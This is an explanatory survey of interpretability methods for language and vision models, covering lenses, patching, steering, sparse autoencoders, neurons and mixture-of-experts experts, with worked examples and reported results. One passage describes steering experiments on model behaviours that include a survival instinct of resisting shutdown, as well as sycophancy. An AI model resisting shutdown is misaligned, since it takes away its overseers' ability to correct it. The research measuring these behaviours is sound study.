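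Suppose a model has a vocabulary of only two words, "Paris" and "London", and their scores are the first and second numbers of the final vector. If the vector at layer 10 is (1, 3) and later layers add (4, 0), the logit lens gives "London" at layer 10 and "Paris" at the end. The early result is correct, since "London" had the higher score at layer 10. If layer 10 instead stores the two scores in the opposite order and later layers swap them, the vector (1, 3) means that "Paris" is ahead. The logit lens still gives "London", which is now wrong, but a tuned lens can learn the swap.

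The logit lens assumes that all layers use the same output space, so that a direction stands for the same word at layer 10 as at the last layer. The tuned lens assumes only that an affine map connects each layer's space to the last layer's. But it is trained to match the model's final prediction, so, like a probe, it may pick up information that the model does not use.

Both lenses also assume pre-norm blocks, which normalise the input to each module but not the running sum. The original transformer normalised after each addition. *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* says it is unclear whether step-by-step refinement describes that design, but notes that almost all recent transformers are pre-norm, as are modern recurrent models.

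The Jacobian lens, which Gurnee and colleagues introduced in 2026, measures influence on later outputs. As Barez and colleagues define it, the lens averages the derivative of the final residual stream with respect to an earlier one, over many prompts and over all pairs of a position t and the same or a later position t′:

$$J_l = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final}}^{t'}}{\partial h_l^{t}}\right], \qquad \text{JacobianLens}(h_l) = W_U\,\text{Norm}(J_l h_l)$$

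The Jacobian lens ranks words by how strongly an activation tends to promote them, now or later in the text. This can reveal an intermediate step in the model's reasoning that is not its next word. The rows of W_U J_l can also serve as steering vectors. According to *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026), Gurnee and colleagues claim that the lens identifies an internal "workspace" (a term from a psychological theory of consciousness) in language models.

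The Jacobian lens relies on gradients, so, like them, it is less accurate for large changes. It also averages over prompts, so if an activation promotes "bank" in half of them and suppresses it equally in the other half, the lens shows no influence. Barez and colleagues note that the lens reads single tokens, so a long word such as "photoperiodism" may appear only as "photo". They also note that it works best in intermediate layers, roughly 38% to 92% of the way through Claude Sonnet 4.5. Readings from earlier layers are noisy, and those from later layers approach the model's output.

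### Activation patching and steering

Activation patching has four steps:

1. Choose two inputs that differ in the property of interest, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in", and a measure of the output, such as the score of "Paris" minus the score of "Rome".
2. Run the model on the first input and save its activations.
3. Run it on the second input, replace one activation with the saved one, and let the model compute everything that follows.
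4. Record the change in the output measure, then repeat for other places.

An analyst can also patch a single direction instead of the whole vector. If w is a direction of length 1 found by a probe, h₁ the saved activation and h₂ the current one, the patched activation is

$$h_2' = h_2 + (w\cdot h_1 - w\cdot h_2)\,w$$

Barez and colleagues conclude that the direction contains information the model uses if the output moves towards that of the first input. Erasing the direction is a weaker test when it has no effect, because the model may store a second copy of the information elsewhere.

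Steering adds a vector that summarises many examples. Contrastive activation addition, a common version, works as follows:

1. Collect pairs of texts, one that shows a behaviour and one that shows its opposite.
2. Record the activations at one layer and average them separately for each side.
3. Subtract one average from the other to get the steering vector v_l.
4. While the model generates text, replace h_l with h_l + m v_l, where the multiplier m sets the strength and sign.

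Both procedures require the analyst to decide what counts as the same place in two runs. In a transformer, this means the same layer and the corresponding token position. Replacing one vector leaves the vectors at other positions in that layer unchanged, so the analyst can test one token at a time.

In a recurrent model, replacing a token's vector has a different effect from replacing the state. For example, suppose the state follows the rule h_t = 0.5h_{t−1} + x_t, and the inputs are (4, 2) in the first run and (0, 6) in the second. After two tokens, the states are 4 and 6. Copying only the first token's input into the second run gives a state of 0.5 × 4 + 6 = 8, which combines the first run's first token with the second run's second token. Copying the first run's state after the second token gives 4, which replaces the contributions of both tokens in the second run. A state patch after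 token 50 may therefore replace information about all 50 tokens, but in Mamba it doesn't patch information that travels through the convolution.

In a diffusion model, two runs can hold different kinds of content at the same layer, position and step. One run may already have a word at position 7 while the other still has a mask there. Giving both inputs the same pattern of masks avoids this for a single step, but the runs can diverge again at the next one.

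### The transfer test on Mamba and RWKV

Paulo, Marshall and Belrose ran an early broad test of these tools on recurrent language models in *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (2024). They trained tuned lenses on three sizes of Mamba and on RWKV-v4, all pretrained on the same text collection, the Pile. As in transformers, the tuned lens predicted the next token better than the logit lens at every layer, and its predictions improved steadily with depth.

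The logit lens gave much worse readings in Mamba's early layers than in RWKV-v4's, though it performed similarly on both models in later layers. These Mamba models have tied embeddings, meaning that one matrix both turns tokens into vectors at the start and turns vectors into scores at the end. In the first layers, the vector is still close to the input token's embedding, so the lens returns the input token. RWKV-v4 is also recurrent but has separate matrices, so the problem comes from the tied embeddings and not from recurrence. An analyst should check for tied embeddings before interpreting early readings on any architecture.

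Paulo and colleagues compared steering in Mamba 2.8B and BTLM-3B, a transformer of similar size pretrained on the same data. They fine-tuned both models on the same conversations and used multiple-choice questions about seven behaviours, such as whether the model resists being shut down. They took the steering vector from the position of the answer letter and, for each steering strength, reported the layer with the largest effect.

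Steering changed the probability of a behaviour by at most 0.15 on Mamba (for survival instinct) and 0.2 on BTLM (for hallucination). These maxima are for different behaviours, so they are not directly comparable. For several behaviours, including sycophancy and refusal, steering had little or no effect on either model. Of two larger models, RWKV-v5 7B often responded less than Llama-2-7B, but more consistently as the steering strength changed. Paulo and colleagues had expected the compressed state to make recurrent models easier to steer, but the results do not support this.

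The same subtraction of averages can also produce steering vectors from the recurrent state. Steering with these vectors changed the behaviour of both Mamba and RWKV. Combining state steering with ordinary steering usually helped slightly, but for every behaviour the combined effect was smaller than the sum of the separate effects. This is probably because a vector added to the residual stream also enters the state, so the two interventions partly repeat each other.

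State steering is convenient because the state carries an added vector forward to later tokens. Paulo and colleagues added the vector only once, at the last token before the response, whereas in ordinary steering they added it at every generated token. A vector built from "use French" minus "write in English" made RWKV-v5 write a story in French about a dog. They give this and similar stories as examples but don't measure how often the method works.

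In the last part of the test, Paulo and colleagues fine-tuned Mamba and BTLM on eleven tasks to answer correctly when a prompt mentioned "Alice" and wrongly when it mentioned "Bob". They trained probes on easy Alice questions, then tested whether the probes could recover the correct answer on hard Bob questions. The score is the probability that a probe ranks a true case above a false one, so random guessing scores 0.5. A probe based on the difference between class averages scored 0.78 on Mamba and 0.75 on BTLM, and logistic regression scored 0.76 and 0.69. On two arithmetic tasks, the probes averaged about 0.5 on both models.

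The lenses and probes read only the residual stream, so these results give little evidence about what the recurrent state contains. The study also left out circuit analysis. *A Circuit, Not The Circuit* (Jiang and Zhang, 2026) cites two 2024 projects that extended this kind of work to Mamba. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso adapted a form of attribution patching and the circuit analysis of the Mary and John name task. Sharma and colleagues adapted a method for locating and editing facts, and traced factual associations to state-space layers in the middle of the network.

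### Whether a located circuit is unique

Jiang and Zhang tested whether such a search finds the only set of components responsible for a behaviour. They studied a gate in Mamba that controls how strongly each token writes to the recurrent state. A large gate value overwrites the state, and a small one preserves it. The gate responds unusually strongly to boundary tokens, such as newlines and the marker that opens a text. They call this the state sink, after the attention sink in transformers, which put a lot of attention on the first token.

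In Mamba-1 every channel has its own gate value, while in Mamba-2 a group of channels, called a head, shares one. Jiang and Zhang selected one set of Mamba-2 heads, the specialists, because their gates respond strongly to the opening marker but not to the other token classes tested. They selected a second set, the top-activation heads, for having the highest activations. In the 2.7-billion-parameter model, only 13 of the 254 top-activation heads are also specialists.

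They then silenced each set and measured how much worse the model predicted the next token than when they silenced random sets of the same size. The table gives the extra loss in nats. One nat means the probability of the correct token falls by a factor of about 2.7. "Only" means they left the shared heads active.

| Model and predicted tokens | Specialists | Top-activation heads | Specialists only | Top-activation only |
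|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3B, start of text | 0.81 | 3.22 | −1.11 | 2.01 |
| 1.3B, newlines | 1.76 | 8.24 | −1.29 | 3.53 |
| 2.7B, start of text | 1.70 | 2.40 | 0.82 | −0.16 |
| 2.7B, newlines | 6.79 | 7.34 | 6.58 | 1.68 |

Both full sets matter in every row, so an analyst who had tried only one selection rule could have mistaken its result for the whole circuit. The shared heads also matter on their own, with an extra loss of 1.02 to 3.40 nats, but they don't account for the whole effect. The evidence that the two sets work separately is weaker than their small overlap suggests. With the shared heads left out, both sets did more damage than random heads only for newlines in the larger model. In the smaller model, the specialists' effect depended on the 11 heads they shared with the other set.

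The signal that identified the specialist heads also did not account for most of their effect. Changing the input-dependent part of the gate altered the loss by at most 0.16 nats, while silencing the same heads' outputs raised it by 1.5 to 7.3 nats. The gate intervention was mild because it left a learned default value in place. In Mamba-1, a stronger intervention that set the whole gate value to zero raised the loss at the start of a text by 1.7 to 3.0 nats.

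The specialists do affect behaviour. When Jiang and Zhang hid a fact in a 1,024-token text, Mamba-2 2.7B retrieved it in all 30 trials, but in none after they silenced the specialists. Silencing other heads with similarly large gate activations left retrieval intact. To test whether a located set is the whole circuit, Jiang and Zhang recommend selecting components again by a different rule and silencing the parts of the two sets that don't overlap, which takes only two more ablation runs.

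### Size-matched controls in MambaVision

Removing a component can also do damage for reasons unrelated to the information it held. MambaVision is an image classifier with convolutional early stages and two later stages, each with Mamba blocks followed by attention blocks. If removing one type of block does more damage than removing the other, the difference could therefore reflect the blocks' position in the network.

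Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, used a control to separate these explanations. They removed a block by replacing its output x with its average x̄ over reference images, which changes the residual stream by x̄ − x. For the control, they shuffled the channels of that change before adding it, so (3, 0, −4) might become (−4, 3, 0). The shuffled change has the same length and is added at the same place, but its direction no longer depends in the same way on what the block computed. If the real change does more damage than shuffled ones, the block's content matters.

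They tested every block on 50,000 ImageNet images with ten shuffles each. In the smallest model, MambaVision-T, removing an attention block lowered accuracy by 0.49 percentage points on average, and removing a Mamba block lowered it by 0.18. The shuffled changes lowered accuracy by almost as much as the real ones, with an average difference of 0.016 points, so the larger drop for attention blocks doesn't show that they contribute more. The network was more sensitive to disturbances at their positions. It is unknown whether this comes from the block type or from depth, because the two always go together in this architecture.

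The control can detect content in other models. In DeiT-Small, a vision transformer, removing a layer's attention output did up to 4.2 points more damage than shuffled changes did. Removing a single block's output in MambaVision-T does so little damage that a large difference is hardly possible. Kousar and Zia therefore also divided the typical content effect by the typical damage. The result was 0.20 for MambaVision-T, 0.24 for Swin-T and 0.91 for DeiT-Small. By this measure, MambaVision-T is similar to Swin-T, and it would be wrong to conclude that its blocks contain nothing specific.

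Removing the six Mamba blocks one at a time lowered performance by a total of about 1.1 points, while removing them together lowered it by 3.9. For the six attention blocks, the figures were about 3.0 and 20.6. Shuffled changes to the same groups, with the alignment between blocks preserved, lowered performance by only 1.8 points for the Mamba blocks and 7.8 for the attention blocks. The blocks of each type therefore carry information collectively, and the others can largely compensate when one is missing.

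Kousar and Zia also tested how much the Mamba blocks depend on adjusting their recurrent update to the image. They fixed the update parameters at reference values for each image position in all Mamba blocks at once. Across three model sizes, this did 20% to 32% as much damage as disabling the blocks entirely. Much of the blocks' contribution therefore remains without the input-dependent selection that distinguishes Mamba from earlier state-space models.

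Hase and colleagues found that the layer where patching locates a fact in a language model isn't necessarily the best layer for editing it. The same caution applies to editing facts in Mamba.

### Masked and unmasked positions in diffusion models

In *DLM-Scope*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on two diffusion language models, Dream-7B and LLaDA-8B. Unlike a left-to-right model, a diffusion model has both masked and unmasked positions. The activation at an unmasked position represents a known word in its context, while the activation at a masked position represents a prediction of a missing word. An SAE trained on one kind of position may not describe the other well, so they trained a separate SAE for each.

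The SAEs were tested by replacing the residual stream at one layer with the SAE's reconstruction and measuring the change in loss on masked tokens. In left-to-right models, this replacement usually raises the loss because the reconstruction omits some information. In the early layers of Dream and LLaDA, it sometimes lowered the loss, particularly in Dream when only a few dictionary entries could be active. This decrease was absent or much weaker in Qwen-2.5-7B, a left-to-right model.

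A perfect reconstruction would leave the loss unchanged, so a fall in loss, like a rise, means that the SAE has altered the computation. It is not evidence of a more faithful reconstruction. The SAE may have removed noise that hindered the model, but the experiment does not show why the loss fell.

Steering a diffusion model also requires choosing which steps and positions to steer. Because each step recomputes the activations, a vector added at one step affects the next only by changing which words are chosen. Wang and colleagues therefore added the vector at every step. They steered all positions in Dream and only the masked positions in LLaDA.

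The steering score is the increase in a target concept in the generated text, plus 0.3 times the relative fall in perplexity. Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a language model, and higher perplexity usually means less fluent text. The table compares Dream with Qwen at six layers.

| Layer | Qwen | Dream, SAE for unmasked positions | Dream, SAE for masked positions |
|---|---|---|---|
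| 1 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| 5 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| 10 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| 14 | 0.14 | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| 23 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| 27 | −0.02 | 0.38 | 0.29 |

Dream did better than Qwen at most layers, especially the deepest, but worse at layer 14. The comparison favours Dream in one respect, because Dream received the vector at all 30 denoising steps while Qwen received it in a single left-to-right pass. The evaluation used only five opening phrases for each feature and 30 generated tokens. The results therefore show that SAE steering works on diffusion models, but not that they are inherently easier to steer.

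Wang and colleagues also tracked the active dictionary entries while Dream solved maths problems. When the model first filled the positions it was most confident about, the entries at a position kept changing in deep layers even after its word was fixed. Words chosen later can still change the representation at that position because attention runs in both directions. An analyst may therefore get different results from reading a position when its word appears and reading it at the end.

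Dictionaries trained on the base version of Dream also carried over to its instruction-tuned version at every layer tested except the deepest, layer 27. At the other layers, they had almost the same effect on the loss as dictionaries trained on the tuned model.

### When to intervene during denoising

Steering at every step can waste effort on steps that no longer affect the property being steered. In *Steering Without Breaking*, Zhou, Roy and Gangadharaiah (2026) used SAEs to measure when topic, sentiment and style emerge in four diffusion models. They selected dictionary entries that distinguish, for example, positive from negative reviews, and tracked how these entries grew during generation.

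In MDLM, a model with 124 million parameters, topic reached half of its final growth after 2% of the denoising process, while sentiment took 23%. In Dream, all three attributes emerged in the last quarter of the process. Zhou and colleagues suggest that this is because Dream started from the weights of a left-to-right model.

They used these measurements to vary the steering strength. If f_b is the share of an attribute's growth that occurs in block b of the denoising steps, the weight for that block is

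$$w_b = \frac{f_b}{\max_{b'} f_{b'}}$$

For topic in MDLM, the first of eight blocks accounts for 71% of the growth and gets a weight of 1. A block with 10% of the growth would get 0.14, whereas uniform steering gives every block a weight of 1.

The table shows averages for steering one attribute at a time. Confidence is a separate classifier's score for how likely the text is to have the target attribute. Fluency is a language model's rating of the text from 1 to 5. For LLaDA, fluency is a better guide to quality than perplexity, because strong steering produced repetitive text with low perplexity.

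| Model | Confidence, uniform / adaptive | Perplexity, uniform / adaptive | Fluency, unsteered / uniform / adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| MDLM | 89.5% / 89.1% | 86.3 / 59.7 | 2.32 / 2.06 / 2.15 |
| SEDD | 97.7% / 89.1% | 83.8 / 48.9 | 2.23 / 2.00 / 2.17 |
| LLaDA | 95.0% / 84.8% | 35.2 / 5.5 | 3.56 / 2.56 / 2.97 |
| Dream | 99.5% / 98.8% | 35.8 / 20.8 | 3.75 / 2.05 / 2.21 |

Adaptive steering preserved quality better on all four models. It barely reduced control on MDLM and Dream, but the classifier's confidence fell by about nine points on SEDD and ten on LLaDA. Part of the gain in quality may come from steering less overall, since no weight exceeds 1.

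Comparisons at equal control are fairer. When both methods reached the same confidence, adaptive steering produced better text in 82.2% of cases. But when both produced text of the same quality, adaptive steering had the higher confidence in only 46.7% of cases, so its advantage depends on which measure the analyst holds fixed.

Dream was also the main exception when Zhou and colleagues steered several attributes together. Adaptive steering lowered its fluency to 1.34, compared with 1.69 for uniform steering. Adding a simple contrastive vector to the residual stream, without an SAE, kept fluency at 2.23 but gave lower confidence than adaptive steering (84.7% against 95.8%). Because all of Dream's attributes emerge in the same short period, changing the timing of steering does little to separate them.

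## Which unit to study, from neurons to experts

Once an analyst has chosen a layer and a position, the next decision is which part of the activations there to treat as meaningful. Researchers use four main units:

- A neuron is one hidden unit of an MLP, and it outputs a single number. In a convolutional network, researchers usually count each channel as a neuron.
- A direction is a fixed pattern across all the numbers in a vector. The projection of the vector onto the direction measures how strongly the pattern is present.
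- An SAE feature is one entry in an SAE's dictionary. It has a direction too, but one that the SAE learned and that may not match a feature the model uses.
- An expert is a whole sub-network of an MoE layer.

### Preferred axes

An MLP applies its nonlinearity to each hidden number separately, so its output depends on the choice of axes. For example, ReLU turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). Rotating the axes by 45 degrees first turns (1, −1) into (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, so rotating back gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0). Rotating the neurons therefore changes what the network computes, which may lead training to align useful quantities with single neurons. Channels in Mamba-1 are reasonable units to study for a similar reason, since each has its own gate value.

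The residual stream has no such axes. The modules read a vector h by multiplying it by a matrix W. Take any rotation R, replace every residual vector h with Rh and every reading matrix W with WRᵀ, and rotate everything the modules write in the same way. Then

$$(WR^{\top})(Rh) = Wh$$

and the model gives the same outputs, although every coordinate of the residual stream has changed. There is no reason for the 57th coordinate to mean anything on its own. In practice the symmetry isn't perfect, because common optimisers adjust each coordinate separately and can favour some axes.

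A preferred axis makes a neuron worth examining but doesn't guarantee that it has one meaning. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) tested this in language models with sparse probes, which are limited to a few neurons when recovering a property. It found clear examples of neurons with a single meaning and of properties spread over polysemantic neurons, which respond to unrelated things.

### Directions and superposition

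The linear representation hypothesis holds that a model represents each feature as a direction and its strength as the distance along that direction. An activation vector x is then approximately a weighted sum:

$$x \approx \sum_i z_i d_i$$

where d_i is the direction of feature i and z_i its strength. The superposition hypothesis adds that a model can represent more features than it has dimensions. The directions can't all be perpendicular in that case, but the errors stay small as long as few features are active at once.

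For example, a model can represent three features in two dimensions by placing their directions 120 degrees apart, at (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). If only the first feature is active, with strength 1, the activation is (1, 0). Projecting it onto the three directions gives 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and a ReLU sets the negative values to 0, so the model recovers the features exactly. If the first two are active, each with strength 1, the activation is (0.5, 0.87) and the recovered strengths are 0.5, 0.5 and 0, so the model identifies the right features but halves their strengths. If all three are active with equal strength, the directions cancel to (0, 0) and the model recovers nothing.

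In this example the first coordinate responds to all three features, so it is polysemantic. But polysemantic neurons don't prove superposition. The forum post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* gives three other explanations: the features may be perpendicular but not aligned with the neurons, the representation may be non-linear, or the model may compose its representation without separate features. In the simplest case of the first explanation, two features lie along (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). Both neurons respond to both features, even though two dimensions have room for both. Rotating the axes would separate these two features, but no rotation can separate three features in two dimensions. Separating three requires a dictionary with more entries than the activation has dimensions.

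### How sparse autoencoders learn a dictionary

An SAE learns such a dictionary from examples. Its encoder computes the strengths z from an activation x, and its decoder rebuilds the activation:

$$z = \sigma\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x-b_{\text{pre}})+b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{pre}}$$

The columns of W_dec are the directions of the entries, the b terms are learned offsets, and σ is a function that sets most strengths to zero. A common version uses ReLU for σ and minimises

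$$\mathcal{L} = \|x-\hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda\sum_i |z_i|$$

The first term penalises poor reconstruction, and the second, the L1 penalty, penalises active entries. The L1 penalty also makes strengths too small. If one entry should have strength 3 and λ is 1, the SAE minimises (3 − z)² + z, which gives z = 2.5. A TopK SAE drops the penalty and keeps only the s largest strengths for each input. This removes the shrinkage, but because s is fixed in advance, an input with more than s features loses some of them.

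*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) used an SAE to extract many interpretable features from a one-layer transformer. SAEs can also find features in image models that single neurons don't show. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (Gorton, 2024) trained SAEs on the early layers of a convolutional classifier that researchers had already studied neuron by neuron. The known curve-detecting neurons had gaps, and the SAEs found additional curve detectors that filled some of them. The SAEs also split some polysemantic neurons into simpler parts.

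Three of the failure modes that Barez and colleagues list matter most for the choice of unit. The first is splitting, where a small dictionary may have one entry for mathematics but a larger one has separate entries for algebra and geometry. The number of features an analyst finds therefore depends partly on the dictionary size.

Absorption is harder to notice. Suppose a model represents "starts with S" as (1, 0) and "snake" as (0, 1), so the word "snake" produces (1, 1). A dictionary with these two directions needs both entries at strength 1 to reconstruct the word, for a total L1 penalty of 2λ. If (0.71, 0.71) replaces the second direction, that entry alone reconstructs the word equally well at strength 1.41, for a penalty of 1.41λ. Training favours the lower penalty. The "starts with S" entry still activates on "sun" and "stone" but not on "snake", even though the model represents the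 first letter there. Training a TopK SAE also favours absorption, because it frees a place for another entry. An inactive entry is therefore weak evidence that the model isn't representing the feature.

The entries an SAE learns also depend on its random seed. Paulo and Belrose found in 2025 that two SAEs with 131,000 entries, trained on the same activations from Llama 3 8B, shared only about 30% of their entries. TopK SAEs were less stable than those with an L1 penalty. An analyst who wants to treat an entry as part of the model should at least check that it reappears with a different seed and dictionary size. Good scores are no substitute for this check, because SAEs trained on transformers with random weights also get them. *Methodological disaster zone* also notes that SAEs do worse than simple baselines on the benchmark AxBench.

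### Information that no single direction holds

Studying directions or SAE features assumes that the linear representation hypothesis is at least roughly right. Csordás, Potts, Manning and Geiger (2024) found a counterexample in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*. They trained gated recurrent networks to read a sequence of tokens and repeat it. The smallest networks distinguished positions by magnitude, with a different scale for each position, and the directions for different positions overlapped.

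A two-token version shows why this is a problem. Let A have the code (1, 0) and B the code (0, 1), and let the state be the first token's code plus 0.1 times the second's:

| Sequence | State |
|---|---|
| A, A | (1.1, 0) |
| A, B | (1, 0.1) |
| B, A | (0.1, 1) |
| B, B | (0, 1.1) |

A linear probe can identify the first token by checking which number is larger, but it can't identify the second. The four states lie on a straight line, and the second token alternates between A, B, A and B along it, so no single threshold separates the As from the Bs. The best linear probe gets three of the four right. The state still encodes the second token, because subtracting the first token's code leaves 0.1 times the second's.

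Steering has a related problem in this example, because the same direction edits different positions at different strengths. Starting from A, A, adding 0.1 times (−1, 1) gives A, B, while adding the full vector gives (0.1, 1), which is B, A. An analyst who tries only one strength would misjudge what the direction does. Csordás and colleagues detected the code by training interventions that learned a scaling factor for each position. Patching the whole state also works, but it doesn't separate the tokens.

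Larger networks trained on the same task had linear representations, so the result doesn't show that big recurrent language models store text nonlinearly. Still, a failed linear probe on a small recurrent state is poor evidence that the state lacks the information.

Language models also have representations that need two dimensions. In *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear*, Engels and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week in one circle and the months in another. This conflicts with the idea that every feature is a single direction, though each circle still lies in a plane.

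If Monday is at (1, 0) and the other days are spaced at equal angles around the circle, Tuesday and Sunday have the same first coordinate, 0.62, so a single direction along that axis can't separate them. Seven linear probes, one per day, would all succeed, because a straight line can separate any one day's point from the others. But the analyst would see seven separate features and miss the order of the days.

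A steering vector for "two days later" would fail because moving two days on requires a rotation, which adding a fixed vector can't produce. For example, the vector from Monday to Wednesday is (−1.22, 0.97). Adding it to Thursday, at (−0.90, 0.43), gives (−2.12, 1.41), which is far outside the circle and still closer to Thursday than to any other day.

An SAE may also split the circle across several dictionary entries. Engels and colleagues found such circles by grouping entries with similar directions, rebuilding the activations from one group at a time and plotting the result. Interventions on the circles in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B gave evidence that these models use them to answer questions such as which day comes two days after Monday.

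### The 2026 argument for neurons

An analyst who studies neurons doesn't have to train a dictionary, so the results don't depend on a dictionary's size or random seed. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis for describing a model's computation as SAE features, although many researchers had given up on neurons because so many seemed polysemantic.

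One study used gradient-based attribution to trace circuits through neurons. On a standard test of subject–verb agreement, about 100 neurons were enough to control the model's behaviour. On questions that require the model to go from a city to its state and then to the state's capital, small groups of neurons encoded individual steps, such as finding the state. Steering these groups changed the answer.

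A sparse circuit can include neurons with more than one meaning, since a neuron that helps with agreement in one sentence may do something unrelated in another. Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, goes further in his essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (15 October 2026), arguing that most neurons do have one central meaning and that researchers, himself included, had misread the evidence for polysemanticity.

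Cammarata's best-known example is a neuron in InceptionV1, the classifier in which Gorton later found missing curve detectors. The neuron responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars, and researchers had long cited it as proof that networks combine unrelated concepts. Cammarata now describes it as a detector of V shapes. According to the Hindustan Times, it also responds to foxes and pool tables but not to the face of a dobermann. The new label helps explain the response to pool tables, which "cats or cars" gives no reason to expect.

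Cammarata attributes most of the remaining cases to what he calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron comes to respond to additional, related patterns during training. One neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". *I Can See Everything*, by thezvi, quotes Cammarata's description of a neuron that responded mostly to "pr" but also to strings of encoded characters in web addresses. When he decoded the strings, he found that they contained "pr" words.

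He also reports that in 2023, while at OpenAI, he managed to interpret only 1.7% of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL. With newer AI tools, he estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 have one main meaning. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, about 90% of neuron "poles" had one main meaning, 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are still unexplained. A pole is apparently one sign of a neuron's output, since a neuron can respond to different things when its output is positive and when it is negative.

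The percentages depend much more on what counts as one meaning than on sampling error, which is about four percentage points either way for a figure of 70% from 500 neurons. Cammarata, for example, counts a neuron with small related offshoots as having one main job. The rise from 1.7% to 90% is also not a like-for-like comparison, as thezvi points out.

IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* reports that Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability at Google DeepMind, found the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He thinks the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely, and several of its examples still look polysemantic to him. If any chain of associations counts as one meaning, few neurons could fail to qualify. A stricter test would be to write the label first, use it to predict the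 neuron's activity on new inputs, and compare the result with that of a label listing two or three separate meanings.

The Hindustan Times reports that Nanda also worries a complete picture will be hard to guarantee, because neurons also act in combination. A neuron for pointed objects could contribute to something quite different when a neuron for socks is also active. An analyst who reads the labels one at a time would miss this, even if every label were right.

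The neuron figures also leave open whether models use superposition elsewhere. Each layer of GPT-2 XL has 6,400 MLP neurons, but the residual stream has only 1,600 dimensions. So even if every neuron had a single meaning, the directions that one layer's neurons write to the residual stream couldn't all be perpendicular. An analyst studying the residual stream would still need directions or a dictionary.

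Cammarata calls his essay a working hypothesis. He says he found similar results in models with up to trillions of parameters, including Kimi K3, and has promised the details in a companion paper, which had not appeared when IBTimes UK published its report.

### What an expert responds to

MoE models seem to offer a larger unit with a clear boundary, because the router turns whole experts on and off. The router's choices would be easy to interpret if each expert handled one subject, such as medicine or mathematics, but earlier attempts to find such a pattern mostly failed. *RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) proposes that each expert instead specialises in many narrow, largely unrelated topics.

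They give two reasons to expect this. First, topics that rarely occur together interfere less when they share an expert, just as features that are rarely active together can share dimensions. Second, training usually penalises a router for using its experts unevenly, so if a batch contains only a few subjects, the router has to spread each of them over many experts. The second reason seems weak for OLMoE-1B-7B, one of the models they tested, because its training batches of four million tokens contain text from many documents.

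To test whether each expert has a single domain, Lasy and colleagues estimated how removing each SAE feature would affect the router's choice of an expert. They kept the 20 most influential features per expert and assigned each feature to at most one expert. A language model described the features, and the team sorted the descriptions into about 50 clusters by meaning. If an expert had a single domain, its 20 features should fall into one cluster.

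On average they fell into 11.3 clusters in layer 20 of gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in layer 15 of OLMoE. Random assignment to 50 clusters of equal size would give about 16.6. The experts clearly cover more than one narrow topic, but fewer than chance would produce. The test is strict, because a broad domain such as medicine could span several of the 50 clusters. If the clusters differ in size, the figure for chance should be lower than 16.6, which would bring the experts closer to random.

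RouterInterp uses the same features to describe experts in words. It collects passages in which a feature is active, including some where the router selects the expert and some where it doesn't. A language model then writes one explanation covering all the expert's features. Lasy and colleagues scored each explanation by how well a language model could use it to predict when the expert was active. The average score was 0.60 on OLMoE and 0.49 on gpt-oss-20b, where explanations drawn from the tokens each expert most often receives averaged 0.30. An explanation can therefore help predict routing even when the expert has no single subject, though any errors in the SAE's features carry over into it.

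### Using the router to organise a dictionary

An expert may be a useful boundary for analysis even if it isn't a unit of meaning. *The Router Already Knows* (Bistras and Johnson, 2026) gave each of the 128 experts in one layer of Gemma 4 26B-A4B its own dictionary of 512 entries. When the router selects eight experts for a token, the method uses only those experts' dictionaries, with up to four entries from each.

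Bistras and Johnson compared this design with three controls. Two assigned dictionaries by routing rank, meaning the expert's place from first to eighth in the router's order for that token. The third kept one dictionary per expert but reshuffled the pairing for every sequence of text. They trained each version in two forms, one that reconstructs an expert's output and one, called a transcoder, that predicts that output from the expert's input. The table shows the explained variance, averaged over three seeds.

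| Dictionaries | Stored entries | Candidates per token | Reconstruction | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One per expert | 65,536 | 4,096 | 0.518 | 0.432 |
| One per rank, wide | 65,536 | 65,536 | 0.481 | 0.347 |
| One per rank, narrow | 4,096 | 4,096 | 0.458 | 0.371 |
| Shuffled between experts | 65,536 | 4,096 | 0.387 | 0.118 |

Knowing the expert's identity helped more than having sixteen times as many candidates. Part of the advantage arises because a dictionary for one expert has less to cover. Each expert has 704 hidden neurons and writes to a residual stream of 2,816 dimensions, so its outputs lie in a subspace with at most a quarter as many dimensions. Bistras and Johnson did not measure how much of the gain this explains. They trained on only ten million tokens, so the wide dictionary might catch up with longer training.

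They also did not test whether the dictionary entries are interpretable to people, and Korznikov and colleagues' tests on artificial data suggest that good reconstruction is weak evidence of this. Researchers can instead study the neurons inside each expert directly, without a dictionary. Bistras and Johnson cite a 2026 paper in which Herbst, Wermter and Lee found these neurons less polysemantic than those in ordinary MLPs.

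### Models built for readable units

Another approach is to change the architecture so that its units are easier to interpret. *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (Ternovtsii and Bilak, 2026) trains small language models of 76 to 84 million parameters, with 1,024 tiny experts in each of eight layers. Each expert reads from one direction and writes to one direction, so it is closer to a single neuron with a router than to an expert in gpt-oss.

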